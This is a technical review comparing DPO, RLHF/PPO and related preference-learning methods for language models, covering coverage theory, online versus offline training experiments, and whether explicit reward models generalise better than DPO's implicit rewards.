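Xu, Fu and colleagues prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) that any policy RLHF can reach from a dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but that DPO has further solutions. In their counterexample, the reference policy writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which A is preferred to B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once B's probability is zero, so a policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time minimises it. RLHF cannot reach that policy, because C's probability in its target distribution is a multiple of C's reference probability, which is zero.

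A real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. If the reference model wrote C once in a million responses, a model trained with RLHF could also end up writing C nine times as often as A, but at β = 1 the reward model would have to score C about 15 points above A. The difference between the methods then depends on how extreme the scores can get.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) make this precise in *The Importance of Online Data*. They assume the pairs came from the reference policy and measure coverage by the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which is large when the trained policy favours a response that the data rarely contain. Global coverage means a single limit on this ratio holds for every possible policy. In the toy example the limit is 5, because a policy could write C every time, while the reference writes it 20% of the time. Local coverage requires a limit only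 for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.

The theorems bound how far a trained policy falls short of the best value of the KL-regularised objective. Let ε be the average squared error of the learned rewards (for DPO, the implicit rewards) on responses from the reference policy.

DPO: shortfall ≤ constant · global limit · √ε

RLHF: shortfall ≤ constant · local limit · √ε

The local limit is never larger than the global one, so RLHF's guarantee is at least as good. Without global coverage, DPO and IPO have no guarantee. Suppose again that the reference never produces C, and that DPO's implicit rewards for A and B are both slightly too low, by 0.1. At β = 1, A and B then have a combined probability of e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 goes to C. Any probability on C makes the KL penalty infinite, so the objective is minus infinity.

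RLHF avoids this outcome if the reward model's scores are bounded. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so the trained policy's reward must exceed the reference policy's by at least the size of the trained policy's penalty. If every score lies between −R and R, this gain is at most 2R, so the KL divergence can't exceed 2R/β. Song and colleagues admit that a reward model with unbounded scores would fail in the same way as DPO, but they argue that developers routinely clip or normalise scores, while DPO's implicit reward has no equally natural limit.

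These bounds rank the methods, but they are far too loose to predict the size of the gap. Among N possible responses, the least likely has a reference probability of at most 1/N, so the global limit is at least N, which is extremely large for ordinary text. The local limit can also be huge. A policy that moves 1% of its probability to a response that is very unlikely under the reference can have a ratio of about e^50 at a KL divergence of 0.5.

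The worst cases also leave out what a network learns about one response from training on others. Song and colleagues give an example in which the network represents B as halfway between A and C, and the reference policy writes each response a third of the time. Suppose the labels compare only A and B, and training reaches a margin of 1 in B's favour. Because B is represented as halfway between A and C, C must gain the same margin over B, and the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both labelled responses are now less likely, even though B was preferred. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, this is exactly the target distribution, although no label involved C. A fall in the probability of both labelled responses, a common complaint about DPO, can therefore be a sign of correct extrapolation, but the same extrapolation does harm if C is a bad response.

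### New responses without new scores

In these theorems, DPO's weakness is that its KL penalty acts only on responses in the data. Song and colleagues therefore propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on stored preference pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on the policy's own responses. HyPO needs no labels or scores for those responses, only their probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

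When a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, HyPO achieved a win rate of 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO. HyPO also had a lower KL divergence from the reference model, at 49 compared with 69. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7% for HyPO and 28.4% for DPO. On MT-bench, DPO lowered the starting model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

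New responses can thus help even without reward model queries, because they show how far the policy has moved. But the improvement was modest, and Song and colleagues report that HyPO's summaries still won less often than PPO's had in earlier work.

### Iterative DPO against PPO

Xu and colleagues tested whether the bias towards unseen responses appears in actual training. They began with an artificial problem of eight prompts and eight responses, where the preference pairs covered only some of the prompt-response combinations. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also gave some unseen responses high scores, but PPO's KL penalty kept the policy from exploiting them.

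They then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. DPO reached a safety rate of only 55.4% when the starting model had not been trained on this kind of data. The rate rose to 71.8% when they first fine-tuned that model on the dataset's safe responses. The table compares further changes, all of which start from this fine-tuned model. Helpfulness is scored relative to the model that the dataset's developers released, and higher is better.

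| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the stored pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| DPO without pairs of two safe responses either | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

In each round of iterative DPO, the latest model generated new responses and a learned reward model labelled them. This closed the gap to PPO in safety but not in helpfulness. Filtering the stored preference pairs, without adding new responses, also closed most of the safety gap, so part of that gap came from the quality of the pairs.

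On programming problems, new responses did not close the gap between DPO and PPO. For CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the researchers let each model write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% of the test problems after supervised fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO, and none after offline DPO. Test cases gave almost perfect feedback, so bad labels can't be the reason. One possible reason is that the model still didn't write many of the responses it was trained on. On APPS, another set of programming problems, the model often failed to produce any correct program, and the researchers then used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response.

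PPO's results also depended heavily on tuning, so sampling new responses does not guarantee an improvement if the rest of the algorithm is badly set up. With a small batch size, PPO cut the share of introductory APPS problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalised advantages, larger batches and a slowly updated reference policy brought it to 44.4%.

### Replaying an online run in random order

PPO and DPO differ in more than where their responses come from. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) removed most of the other differences by using the IPO loss, which belongs to the same general family of pair losses as DPO, for both online and offline training.

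The experiments used four datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and side-by-side votes from Chat Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, trained on the human labels, served as the ground truth. It relabelled all the pairs, and both online and offline training started from those relabelled pairs.

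The offline policy trained on the pairs directly. For the online policy, the researchers trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs. The online policy then wrote two new responses to each prompt, and the smaller model labelled them. The policies and the smaller preference models each had 770 million parameters. Because the smaller model was trained only on those pairs, online training used no additional information about the judge.

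The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, so that neither method could win just by moving further from it. They scored each policy by how often the golden model preferred its responses to those of a fixed strong policy. With both methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. At the same divergence, online training generally did better, and its peak was higher on all four datasets, most clearly on summarisation and helpfulness. The offline runs had the advantage of being tuned across three learning rates, three penalty strengths and two training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed setting.

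To test whether coverage explained the gap, the researchers saved every response pair the online policy had written, along with its label, and trained a new policy on them offline. They confirmed that training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run step by step. They then shuffled the pairs, changing only their order. On most datasets, training on the shuffled pairs did little better than ordinary offline training, but on Chat Arena it came much closer to online training. Quality dropped only when the pairs were heavily shuffled.

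The same experiment bears on the role of the labels. The smaller preference model had labelled the shuffled pairs, so the offline policy learned from that model's judgments as well as the online policy's responses, but it still fell behind the online policy.

The researchers also varied who wrote the responses. The golden model labelled all of these pairs.

| Responses in each pair | Result of offline training |
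|---|---|
| The original pairs | Hard to beat |
| Starting policy and online policy after 800 steps | About as good as the original pairs, depending on the dataset |
| Online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Clearly worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, both responses | Barely better than the starting policy |

Offline training did worst on pairs of the best responses, which came from the online policy after 4,000 steps. The online policy won often by then, but the offline policy learned almost nothing from these pairs. The pairs that worked had at least one response from the starting policy or something close to it. The original pairs meet this condition because the researchers had fine-tuned the starting policy on both responses in every pair.

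This failure is less of a problem for coverage theory than it seems. Each pair shows which of two excellent responses is better, but no pair compares an excellent response with an ordinary one, which is the kind the starting policy mostly writes. In the toy example, this is like training on pairs of slightly different versions of C when the policy mostly writes A. Tang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the theory assumes the data cover every response, while the strong policy's data cover very few.

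### Better at judging pairs, worse at writing

Any policy can also be used to classify preference pairs by selecting the response with the higher implicit reward. On the original pairs, Tang and colleagues found that the offline policies agreed with the golden model 60–70% of the time. The online policies agreed slightly less than 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing, yet they produced better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little relation to response quality.

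An offline policy trains on the same pairs throughout, so it fits them increasingly well. The pairs used to train an online policy keep changing, because whenever the policy learns to distinguish two kinds of response, it generates fewer of the worse kind, and the next pairs differ in some other way. Online training also adjusts only the responses that the policy is likely to generate.

Widening the margin between two responses changes a policy's behaviour more when the policy is likely to produce them. Suppose two responses have a probability of 0.4 each, and an update widens their margin by 1 by raising the log weight of one by 0.5 and lowering the other's by 0.5. Their probabilities become 0.60 and 0.22, a large change in what the policy writes. If they start at 0.001 each, the same update moves them to 0.0016 and 0.0006. The loss falls by the same amount in both cases, but in the second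 the policy's behaviour hardly changes unless the network generalises the update to other text.

However, the offline policies had not come close to the optimum. No policy, online or offline, could rank pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance, although the theoretically optimal policy could do so perfectly if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

### How fresh the responses need to be

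In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues confirmed the gap on a larger and more recent model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They varied how often they refreshed the model that wrote the training responses. Even their offline DPO used responses from the starting model, the kind of fixed data that had worked best for Tang's group. The maths columns show accuracy after training with rewards from a verifier. The chat columns show results on two benchmarks of open-ended instructions, judged by GPT-4, after training with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model.

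| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates (maths) or 10 (chat) | 58.9 | 39.3 | 81.6 | 59.4 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates (maths) or 5 (chat) | 57.2 | 39.4 | 78.7 | 60.7 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 55.0 |

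Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement on MATH-500 and a little under half on AlpacaEval 2. Occasionally refreshing the responses recovered essentially all of the rest. This agrees with the finding that slight shuffling is harmless.

When trained on new responses, GRPO showed no advantage over online DPO, even though on the chat tasks GRPO used the size of the reward scores and DPO used only their order. These results also make it unlikely that hard labels caused iterative DPO to fail on programming problems, since online DPO did well on maths with equally simple feedback.

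Two differences from the 2024 experiment limit what the comparison can show about coverage. The reward model was external, so each new response added information about the source of the labels. The researchers also did not compare policies at equal KL divergence, and in some settings they updated the reference policy whenever they refreshed the generating model.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* explains why updating the reference matters. Each perfect round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), so K rounds with a moving reference multiply the original probabilities by exp(Kr/β). In the toy example, two rounds at β = 1 give probabilities of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, which is the target for β = 0.5. With more rounds, the model approaches always writing C. A method that moves the reference therefore weakens the KL penalty as well as refreshing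 the responses. Xu's group also moved the reference in every round of iterative DPO, so part of the gain in safety could come from the weaker penalty.

### Why each batch makes the next one more useful

Earlier coverage theory treated the data as fixed, whereas *Coverage Improvement* analyses how coverage changes during online DPO. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of response pairs and the ground-truth judge labels them. The next policy minimises the DPO loss on that batch alone, always relative to the original reference policy. If the batch is large enough, the new policy is closer to the target than the old one. Its responses resemble the target's more closely, so the next batch is more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round.

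The theory covers policies whose log probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features. Let C measure how poorly the initial policy's responses cover the features that matter under the target, let R limit the initial distance from the target, and let ε be the distance that the developer will accept. Apart from constants, logarithms and the number of features, the required number of labelled pairs is:

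offline: C / ε²

online: the larger of R² / ε² and C · log(R/ε)

With C = 1,000, R = 4 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 100,000 pairs offline and about 3,700 online. Poor coverage increases the number of pairs offline training needs for every gain in precision, whereas in online training it mainly increases the number needed at the start.

Online training still needs a first batch of about C pairs. If the starting policy almost never produces responses that would reveal what the judge prefers, sampling from it is slow too. *Coverage Improvement* describes a fixed distribution that can avoid this problem by spreading responses as evenly as possible across the features. If half of each batch comes from this distribution and half from the current policy, two rounds are enough, and the required number of pairs no longer depends on C. Developers could prepare the fixed half before training, but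 they would need to know the relevant features, which is unrealistic for a large language model.

The proof also assumes that the judge itself labels the new responses. This assumption holds in a setting like that of Lanchantin and colleagues, where the reward model is the judge, so the proof explains why online training should do better there. In the experiment with the golden model, a model trained on the stored pairs labelled the new responses, so the savings in labelled pairs do not apply.

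### When only the best response counts

The offline requirement depends on what training is meant to recover. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) considers a developer who only wants the reward model to rank the best response first, for example to select one answer from many. A "greedy" method optimises its current reward estimate without any special effort to explore.

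Suppose a reward model gives A, B and C scores of 0, 0.3 and 1.1 when the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The target distribution computed from these scores is 0.33, 0.27 and 0.40 instead of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, which lowers the KL-regularised objective by about 0.07. But the reward model still ranks C first, so a developer who always picks the top-scoring response still gets the best one.

Under this standard, Kang proves that the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of offline comparisons, so getting it below ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε). Earlier results for recovering the whole policy required a number proportional to 1/ε. With greedy online training, which refits the reward model on all the data collected so far, the total loss stays bounded no matter how many rounds are run. In theory, then, offline data from the reference policy are enough to find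 the best response quickly.

The assumptions are strong. The true reward must be one the model can express, and every reward function the model can express must score its best response above all others by some minimum amount. The second condition is doubtful for language, because changing a comma in the best answer usually gives one that is almost as good. The exponential rate also includes an unspecified constant, which could be tiny when the reference policy rarely produces good responses. Kang's result is therefore weak evidence that offline data suffice for a chat model, but it does show that theorems about the full target distribution can make new responses seem more necessary than they are.

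### Can coverage theory and the shuffled data both be right?

Shuffling leaves coverage unchanged, so if coverage explained the whole gap, training on the shuffled data should have closed it. On most datasets it did not. This result conflicts less with the coverage theorems than it seems to, because their bounds multiply a coverage limit by √ε, where ε is the error that remains on the data after training, and the theorems take that error as given. Better data help little if the policy fits them poorly, and the offline policies did fit poorly, agreeing with the judge on only 60–70% of pairs.

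These theorems also don't account for the order of the data, because a policy that exactly minimises a loss over a set of pairs is the same in any order. But a real run takes a limited number of small steps, and early in a shuffled run many pairs contain responses that the policy hardly ever writes. The calculation with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.001 suggests that training on such pairs lowers the loss without much improving the policy's behaviour. In the online order, each pair arrives when the policy is likely to write both responses.

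Other results from Tang and colleagues support this explanation. When they replaced IPO with fine-tuning on the winner of each pair, training on the shuffled data closely matched online training. Fine-tuning directly raises the winner's probability, so the policy cannot reduce the loss by lowering the probability of both responses. The researchers also tried policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. As the policies grew, training on the shuffled data came closer to online training on two of the three tasks tested, while ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. Larger networks can probably fit a mixed dataset better, which would make coverage a larger part of the remaining gap. Current models are much larger, so the 2024 result may overstate how much the order of the data matters today.

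IPO itself may add to the difference, since its optimum depends on which responses a given response is compared with. These come from the current policy in online training and from a mixture of policies across the whole run in the shuffled data. The effect is probably small, since IPO's reward gap between A and C in the toy example is about 0.4 whether the comparison responses come from the reference policy or from the target.

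On present evidence, new responses explain much of the gap, but partly because the policy sees them at the right time in training. An experiment could separate the effect of the responses from that of their order by saving the pairs from an online run and training new policies on them in the original, shuffled and reversed orders. Each policy would need to train until its error on held-out pairs from the run stopped falling. The experiment would also need to test both DPO and IPO at several model sizes. If the shuffled-order policies matched the quality of the original-order ones at equal KL divergence once their errors were equally low, coverage would explain the gap and order would affect only the speed of training. If they remained worse despite fitting the pairs equally well, coverage theory would be missing something about on-policy sampling. Repeating the runs with the ground-truth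 judge's labels on the same responses would show how much of any difference comes from the learned preference model.

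## Does a separate reward model generalise better than an implicit one?

Training through a separate reward model often gives a better policy than DPO, even when both start from the same preference pairs and fine-tuned checkpoint. The data processing inequality and the equivalence theorem suggest that the reward model should add nothing DPO could not learn directly. One possible reason for the difference is that an explicit reward ranks unfamiliar responses more accurately than an implicit reward fitted to the same labels.

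### One set of comparisons, two ways to use it

Swamy and colleagues tried to isolate the effect with Pythia models that summarise Reddit posts. Offline DPO trained the policy directly on about 93,000 human comparisons. For online DPO, the researchers first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, using the same starting checkpoint with one added linear layer. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a new pair for the DPO loss. The researchers generated all the summaries in a single batch before DPO training, so the method was only loosely online.

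The table gives win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge and three training runs per method.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

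Offline DPO and online DPO from the fine-tuned model took the same number of gradient steps, so longer training can't explain the differences of 6.4 and 5.9 points. The size of the reward gaps can't explain them either, because the reward model only picked a winner and a loser. This is some evidence against the view that scores matter more than new responses.

The last row is harder to interpret because its runs used the offline DPO policy as their reference, which weakens the KL penalty. At 2.8 billion parameters, these runs also did slightly worse than online DPO from the fine-tuned model.

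### The explanations that Swamy and colleagues doubt

One possible explanation for the gap is better control of the KL divergence. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but point out that the extra KL penalty in HyPO doesn't close the whole gap. SimPO also performs well on several benchmarks without any explicit penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

Extra labelled responses might also help by making the optimisation easier, even if they contain no new information. If so, still more responses should help further. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for online DPO raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

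Reward models might also make better use of varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different policies, so the researchers tested this with a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose the winner. On this dataset, at 1.4 billion parameters, offline DPO reached 56.8%, online DPO from the fine-tuned model 58.8%, and online DPO on top of offline DPO 65.2%. They conclude that the gap between online and offline DPO persists on narrow data.

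Much of the online lead may instead have come from the source of the responses. With both methods starting from the fine-tuned model, the lead fell from 6.4 points to 2.0 when that model had also written the stored pairs. The further rise to 65.2% involved additional training and a new reference policy, and there was no two-epoch DPO run on this dataset to compare it with.

One study could not reject the hypothesis that separate reward models simply generalise better. It tested three reward models on held-out comparisons: a separate one, DPO's implicit reward, and an implicit reward trained without a reference policy. It scored each by the likelihood it gave the human labels, where guessing gives 0.5.

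| Reward model | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Implicit reward without a reference | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Separate reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The reward models ranked in the same order when each had to select the best of many summaries, including summaries written by a DPO policy. This result doesn't explain why they differ, since there is no obvious reason for models that share a checkpoint and a dataset to differ even on familiar data.

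Removing the reference policy from the implicit reward eliminates more than half of the difference between DPO and the separate model, and about four fifths of it at the larger size. Tuning could account for some of the rest, because the researchers trained the separate reward model with a learning rate ten times that of the implicit rewards. A low rate gave them the best DPO policies, but it may not give the best classifiers.

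### Judging a response may be easier than writing one

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that there is a generation-verification gap, meaning that checking an answer is simpler than producing it. The reward would then be a simpler function than the policy that maximises it, and a network could learn the reward from fewer comparisons.

A response of two words shows how a simple reward can require a complicated policy. Suppose the reward is 2 if the second word is right and 0 otherwise, whatever the first word is. The reference policy writes the right second word half of the time after the first word X, but only 10% of the time after Y. A reward model just has to recognise the right second word. The policy has to choose between X and Y before the second word exists, so its probabilities for the first word must reflect what is likely to follow. With β = 1, the target distribution multiplies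 the odds of X over Y by:

(0.5 + 0.5 · e²) / (0.9 + 0.1 · e²) = 4.19 / 1.64 = 2.6

In reinforcement learning, a Q-function values a choice by everything likely to follow it. DPO has to learn a Q-function from the comparisons, because its implicit reward is a sum of such word-by-word terms. A separate reward model only has to learn the simpler reward function from the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then uses the policy's own samples to work out the consequences of each word choice.

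On this account, DPO searches over every policy the network can express, while RLHF's two-stage procedure searches over only those that are optimal for some simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the reinforcement learning step is exact, RLHF returns the same policies as maximum likelihood restricted to that smaller set.

The argument that a separate reward model generalises better assumes that large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could express complicated ones. Without this assumption, standard learning theory gives neither approach an advantage if reward models and policies can express the same functions, because there are as many candidate policies to search as candidate reward models. The assumption is widely accepted, but nobody has a complete theory of why it holds.

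The researchers varied the size of the reward model that selected the best of up to 25 summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better. They offered this as evidence that judging summaries is simple.

### Two tasks where judging is no easier

If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

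The first experiment made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. Offline DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and a further round of online DPO raised it to 23.2%, a gain of only 1.3 points. On summaries of normal length, the same extra round had added 9.6 points.

They then made judging harder by having the reward model predict ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears, in the same order, in a model's summary. The reward model never saw the reference summaries, so predicting the metric exactly would have required reconstructing their text, and a model that could do that could also write the text as its summary. The policy scored 0.354 after offline DPO. A round of online DPO left it at 0.352, while a second epoch of offline DPO brought it to 0.358, so there was still some room to improve.

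Both results fit the prediction, but they also have other possible explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and coverage theory also implies a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict scores that depended on text it was not given. If its scores were poor, its labels on new summaries would have been poor too, whatever made the reward hard to learn. The tests show that online training stops helping under these conditions, but they don't establish whether the relative difficulty of judging and writing is the reason. A more decisive test would vary only how hard it is to write a good response, keeping response length and reward model accuracy fixed.

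### Judging without being able to write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, used a task where writing a correct answer is much harder than judging one. The task involves Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but no known method finds a Hamiltonian cycle quickly in every network. If implicit rewards generalise worse because the model must also learn to write correct answers, they should do badly on this task.

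Researchers trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B on pairs of one correct and one incorrect route through a network. On new pairs, the correct route received the higher implicit reward 99.3% of the time and the higher explicit reward 98.0% of the time. However, the policy used to compute the implicit reward did not generate a single correct route, even for the networks in its training data.

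Their theorem explains how this is possible. An implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, and a very unlikely response can become thousands of times more likely and still be very unlikely. A policy can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of δ without increasing the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy writes a correct route once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy can rank every correct route above every incorrect one and still write a correct route only about once in 45 million attempts.

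This refutes the simplest version of the explanation, in which a model cannot judge responses through its probabilities until it has learned to write them. The version that Swamy and colleagues defend is harder to refute. It concerns how many comparisons a policy needs to write well, and the experiment measured only how well each model ranked responses. But they also use the gap to explain why implicit rewards rank held-out summaries less accurately, and the result with Hamiltonian cycles counts against that part of their account.

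### Implicit rewards depend more on wording

Razin and colleagues propose that implicit rewards rely more on the particular tokens in a response, while explicit rewards rely more on how the network represents the response as a whole. They derive this from how each reward changes during training.

An explicit reward model converts the entire response into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and applies a linear layer to get a score. Training it to score a preferred response higher also raises the scores of responses with similar representations. An implicit reward is built from the probability of each token, and raising one token's probability takes probability away from its alternatives, including synonyms.

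Suppose a prompt has four possible replies, "yes", "sure", "no" and "nope", and "yes" is labelled as preferred to "no". For simplicity, training changes only the last layer of each model and stops when the reward gap between "yes" and "no" is 1, with β = 1. The explicit model has the same hidden representation for "yes" and "sure", and the opposite vector for "no" and "nope".

| Reply | Reference probability | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
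|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| sure | 0.3 | −0.11 | 0.5 |
| no | 0.2 | −0.61 | −0.5 |
| nope | 0.2 | −0.11 | −0.5 |

Both models learn the label equally well. The explicit reward also ranks "sure" above "nope", but the implicit reward gives them the same score because the label contains neither word. Training a real policy updates all its layers, so some of what it learns about "yes" does carry over to "sure". Razin and colleagues' proof that implicit rewards fail on unseen tokens covers only simplified settings, and explicit rewards succeed there only if the hidden representations are well organised.

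They also trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Explicit rewards were usually more accurate on ordinary test pairs and on paraphrased or translated ones. But implicit rewards did about as well or better on two maths datasets and one coding dataset. The main conclusions also held when the explicit reward was instead the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is good.

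According to Swamy and colleagues, Yong Lin and colleagues had shown earlier, in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well than a standard reward model outside the training distribution. The results on maths and code suggest that this gap depends on how the new data differ from the training data. In online training, the prompts often stay the same while the policy's wording changes, and explicit rewards seem to handle that kind of change better.

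### Distilling the reward model into DPO

If an explicit reward model learns more from the preference pairs than an implicit one, a developer could transfer what it has learned to the policy without generating new responses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) does this with distilled preference probability policy optimisation (DP3O).

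They first train an explicit preference model on the stored pairs. For each pair, it gives a probability p̂ that the labelled winner really is the better response. The policy then trains on a mixture of that probability and the original label:

DP3O loss = −average of [ t · log p + (1 − t) · log(1 − p) ]

where t = α + (1 − α) · p̂ and p = σ(β · m)

Here m is the margin between winner and loser, as in DPO. Setting α to 1 gives the DPO loss. Setting it to 0 leaves only the explicit model's probabilities, which is the same as the Bernoulli version of RPO with η = 1, apart from a constant.

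In the example with responses A, B and C, B beats A with probability 0.73. If the explicit model has learned this correctly, the mixture gives B these target probabilities:

| α | If the label favours B | If the label favours A | Average over many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The average target is correct in every row, but a lower α makes each target depend less on which label the pair happened to get. Zhang and colleagues prove that exact probabilities make the training loss less noisy in this way. An inaccurate explicit model adds its own error, which grows as α falls, so the benefit of lowering α depends on the model's accuracy.

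Unlike DPO, DP3O narrows the margin again once the policy's probability p exceeds t.

To test the method, the researchers relabelled Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues with a golden reward model based on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The golden reward model also judged the results. The policies and the explicit preference model started from the same 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia checkpoint. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses per prompt for a third of the prompts, and the explicit model picked the best and worst. The win rates are averages over comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's preferred responses.

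| Method | Average win rate | Rise in golden reward | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 1.22 | 0.92 hours |
| cDPO, constant soft labels | 54.7% | 0.87 | 0.91 hours |
| Distillation with squared error | 64.6% | 1.33 | 1.54 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.39 | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 1.71 | 2.67 hours |

cDPO's poor result shows that softening every label by the same amount doesn't help here. The probabilities have to differ from pair to pair. DP3O also beat the squared-error distillation of Fisch and colleagues.

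DP3O takes about 42% less training time than iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call the two methods' performance comparable, which is generous. DP3O's win rate is 4.7 points higher than DPO's and 4.7 points lower than iterative DPO's, so it closes half of the gap between them. It closes only about a third of the gap in golden reward.

With larger models trained on UltraFeedback, the improvement over DPO was smaller. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% to 17.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 18.2% to 19.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Without length control, the Llama model's win rate was slightly lower than with DPO.

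### Better labels and new responses each add something

An additional experiment by Zhang and colleagues helps to separate the two ingredients of iterative DPO. They ran it again with the policy's own implicit reward choosing the best and worst responses, and the final win rate fell from 72.7% to 66.8%. Together with the results above, this gives all four combinations:

| | Implicit reward only | Explicit preference model |
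|---|---|---|
| Stored responses | 63.3% (DPO) | 68.0% (DP3O) |
| New responses | 66.8% | 72.7% |

Adding the explicit model improves results by 4.7 points on stored responses and 5.9 on new ones. Adding new responses improves them by 3.5 points with the implicit reward and 4.7 with the explicit one. Neither change accounts for the whole gap, and their benefits roughly add up. This fits Tang and colleagues' replay experiment, where a separate model's labels did not close the gap on their own.

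The comparison is not perfectly balanced, because DP3O uses soft labels and iterative DPO uses hard ones. Combining new responses with the explicit reward model's soft labels gave a win rate of 74.3%. DP3O did worse when the soft labels came from an implicit reward.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the explicit model learns more because it is less flexible. For Pythia-1.4B, the explicit model's final layer has about 2,000 parameters, while the layer that produces the policy's token probabilities has about 103 million. They prove that the bound on a preference model's error grows with the number of functions it can express. They also trained both kinds of model on random labels. The implicit reward memorised these labels almost perfectly over three epochs and got worse at predicting the true ones, while the explicit reward stayed close to chance on both the random and the true labels.

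The random-label test is good evidence that implicit rewards memorise more easily in ordinary training, but weaker evidence about what each model could express. Both models have the same 1.4-billion-parameter network beneath their final layers, and a network of that size could probably memorise the labels with longer or more aggressive training. The main comparison raises a separate concern about learning rates. The paper describes the settings as identical, but its appendix lists a rate for the explicit model ten times that for the policies. The random-label test avoids this problem because it used the same rate for both.

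### When many of the labels are wrong

Noisy labels reverse part of the ranking. Zhang and colleagues repeated their main experiment after flipping 30% or 45% of the preference labels at random. The table gives average win rates.

| Method | No flipped labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

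With 30% flipped, iterative DPO was still better than DPO but had fallen behind DP3O. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO made the model much worse than it had been before training. The win rate fell with each round, from 19.3% after the first to 12.8% after the second and 11.3% after the third.

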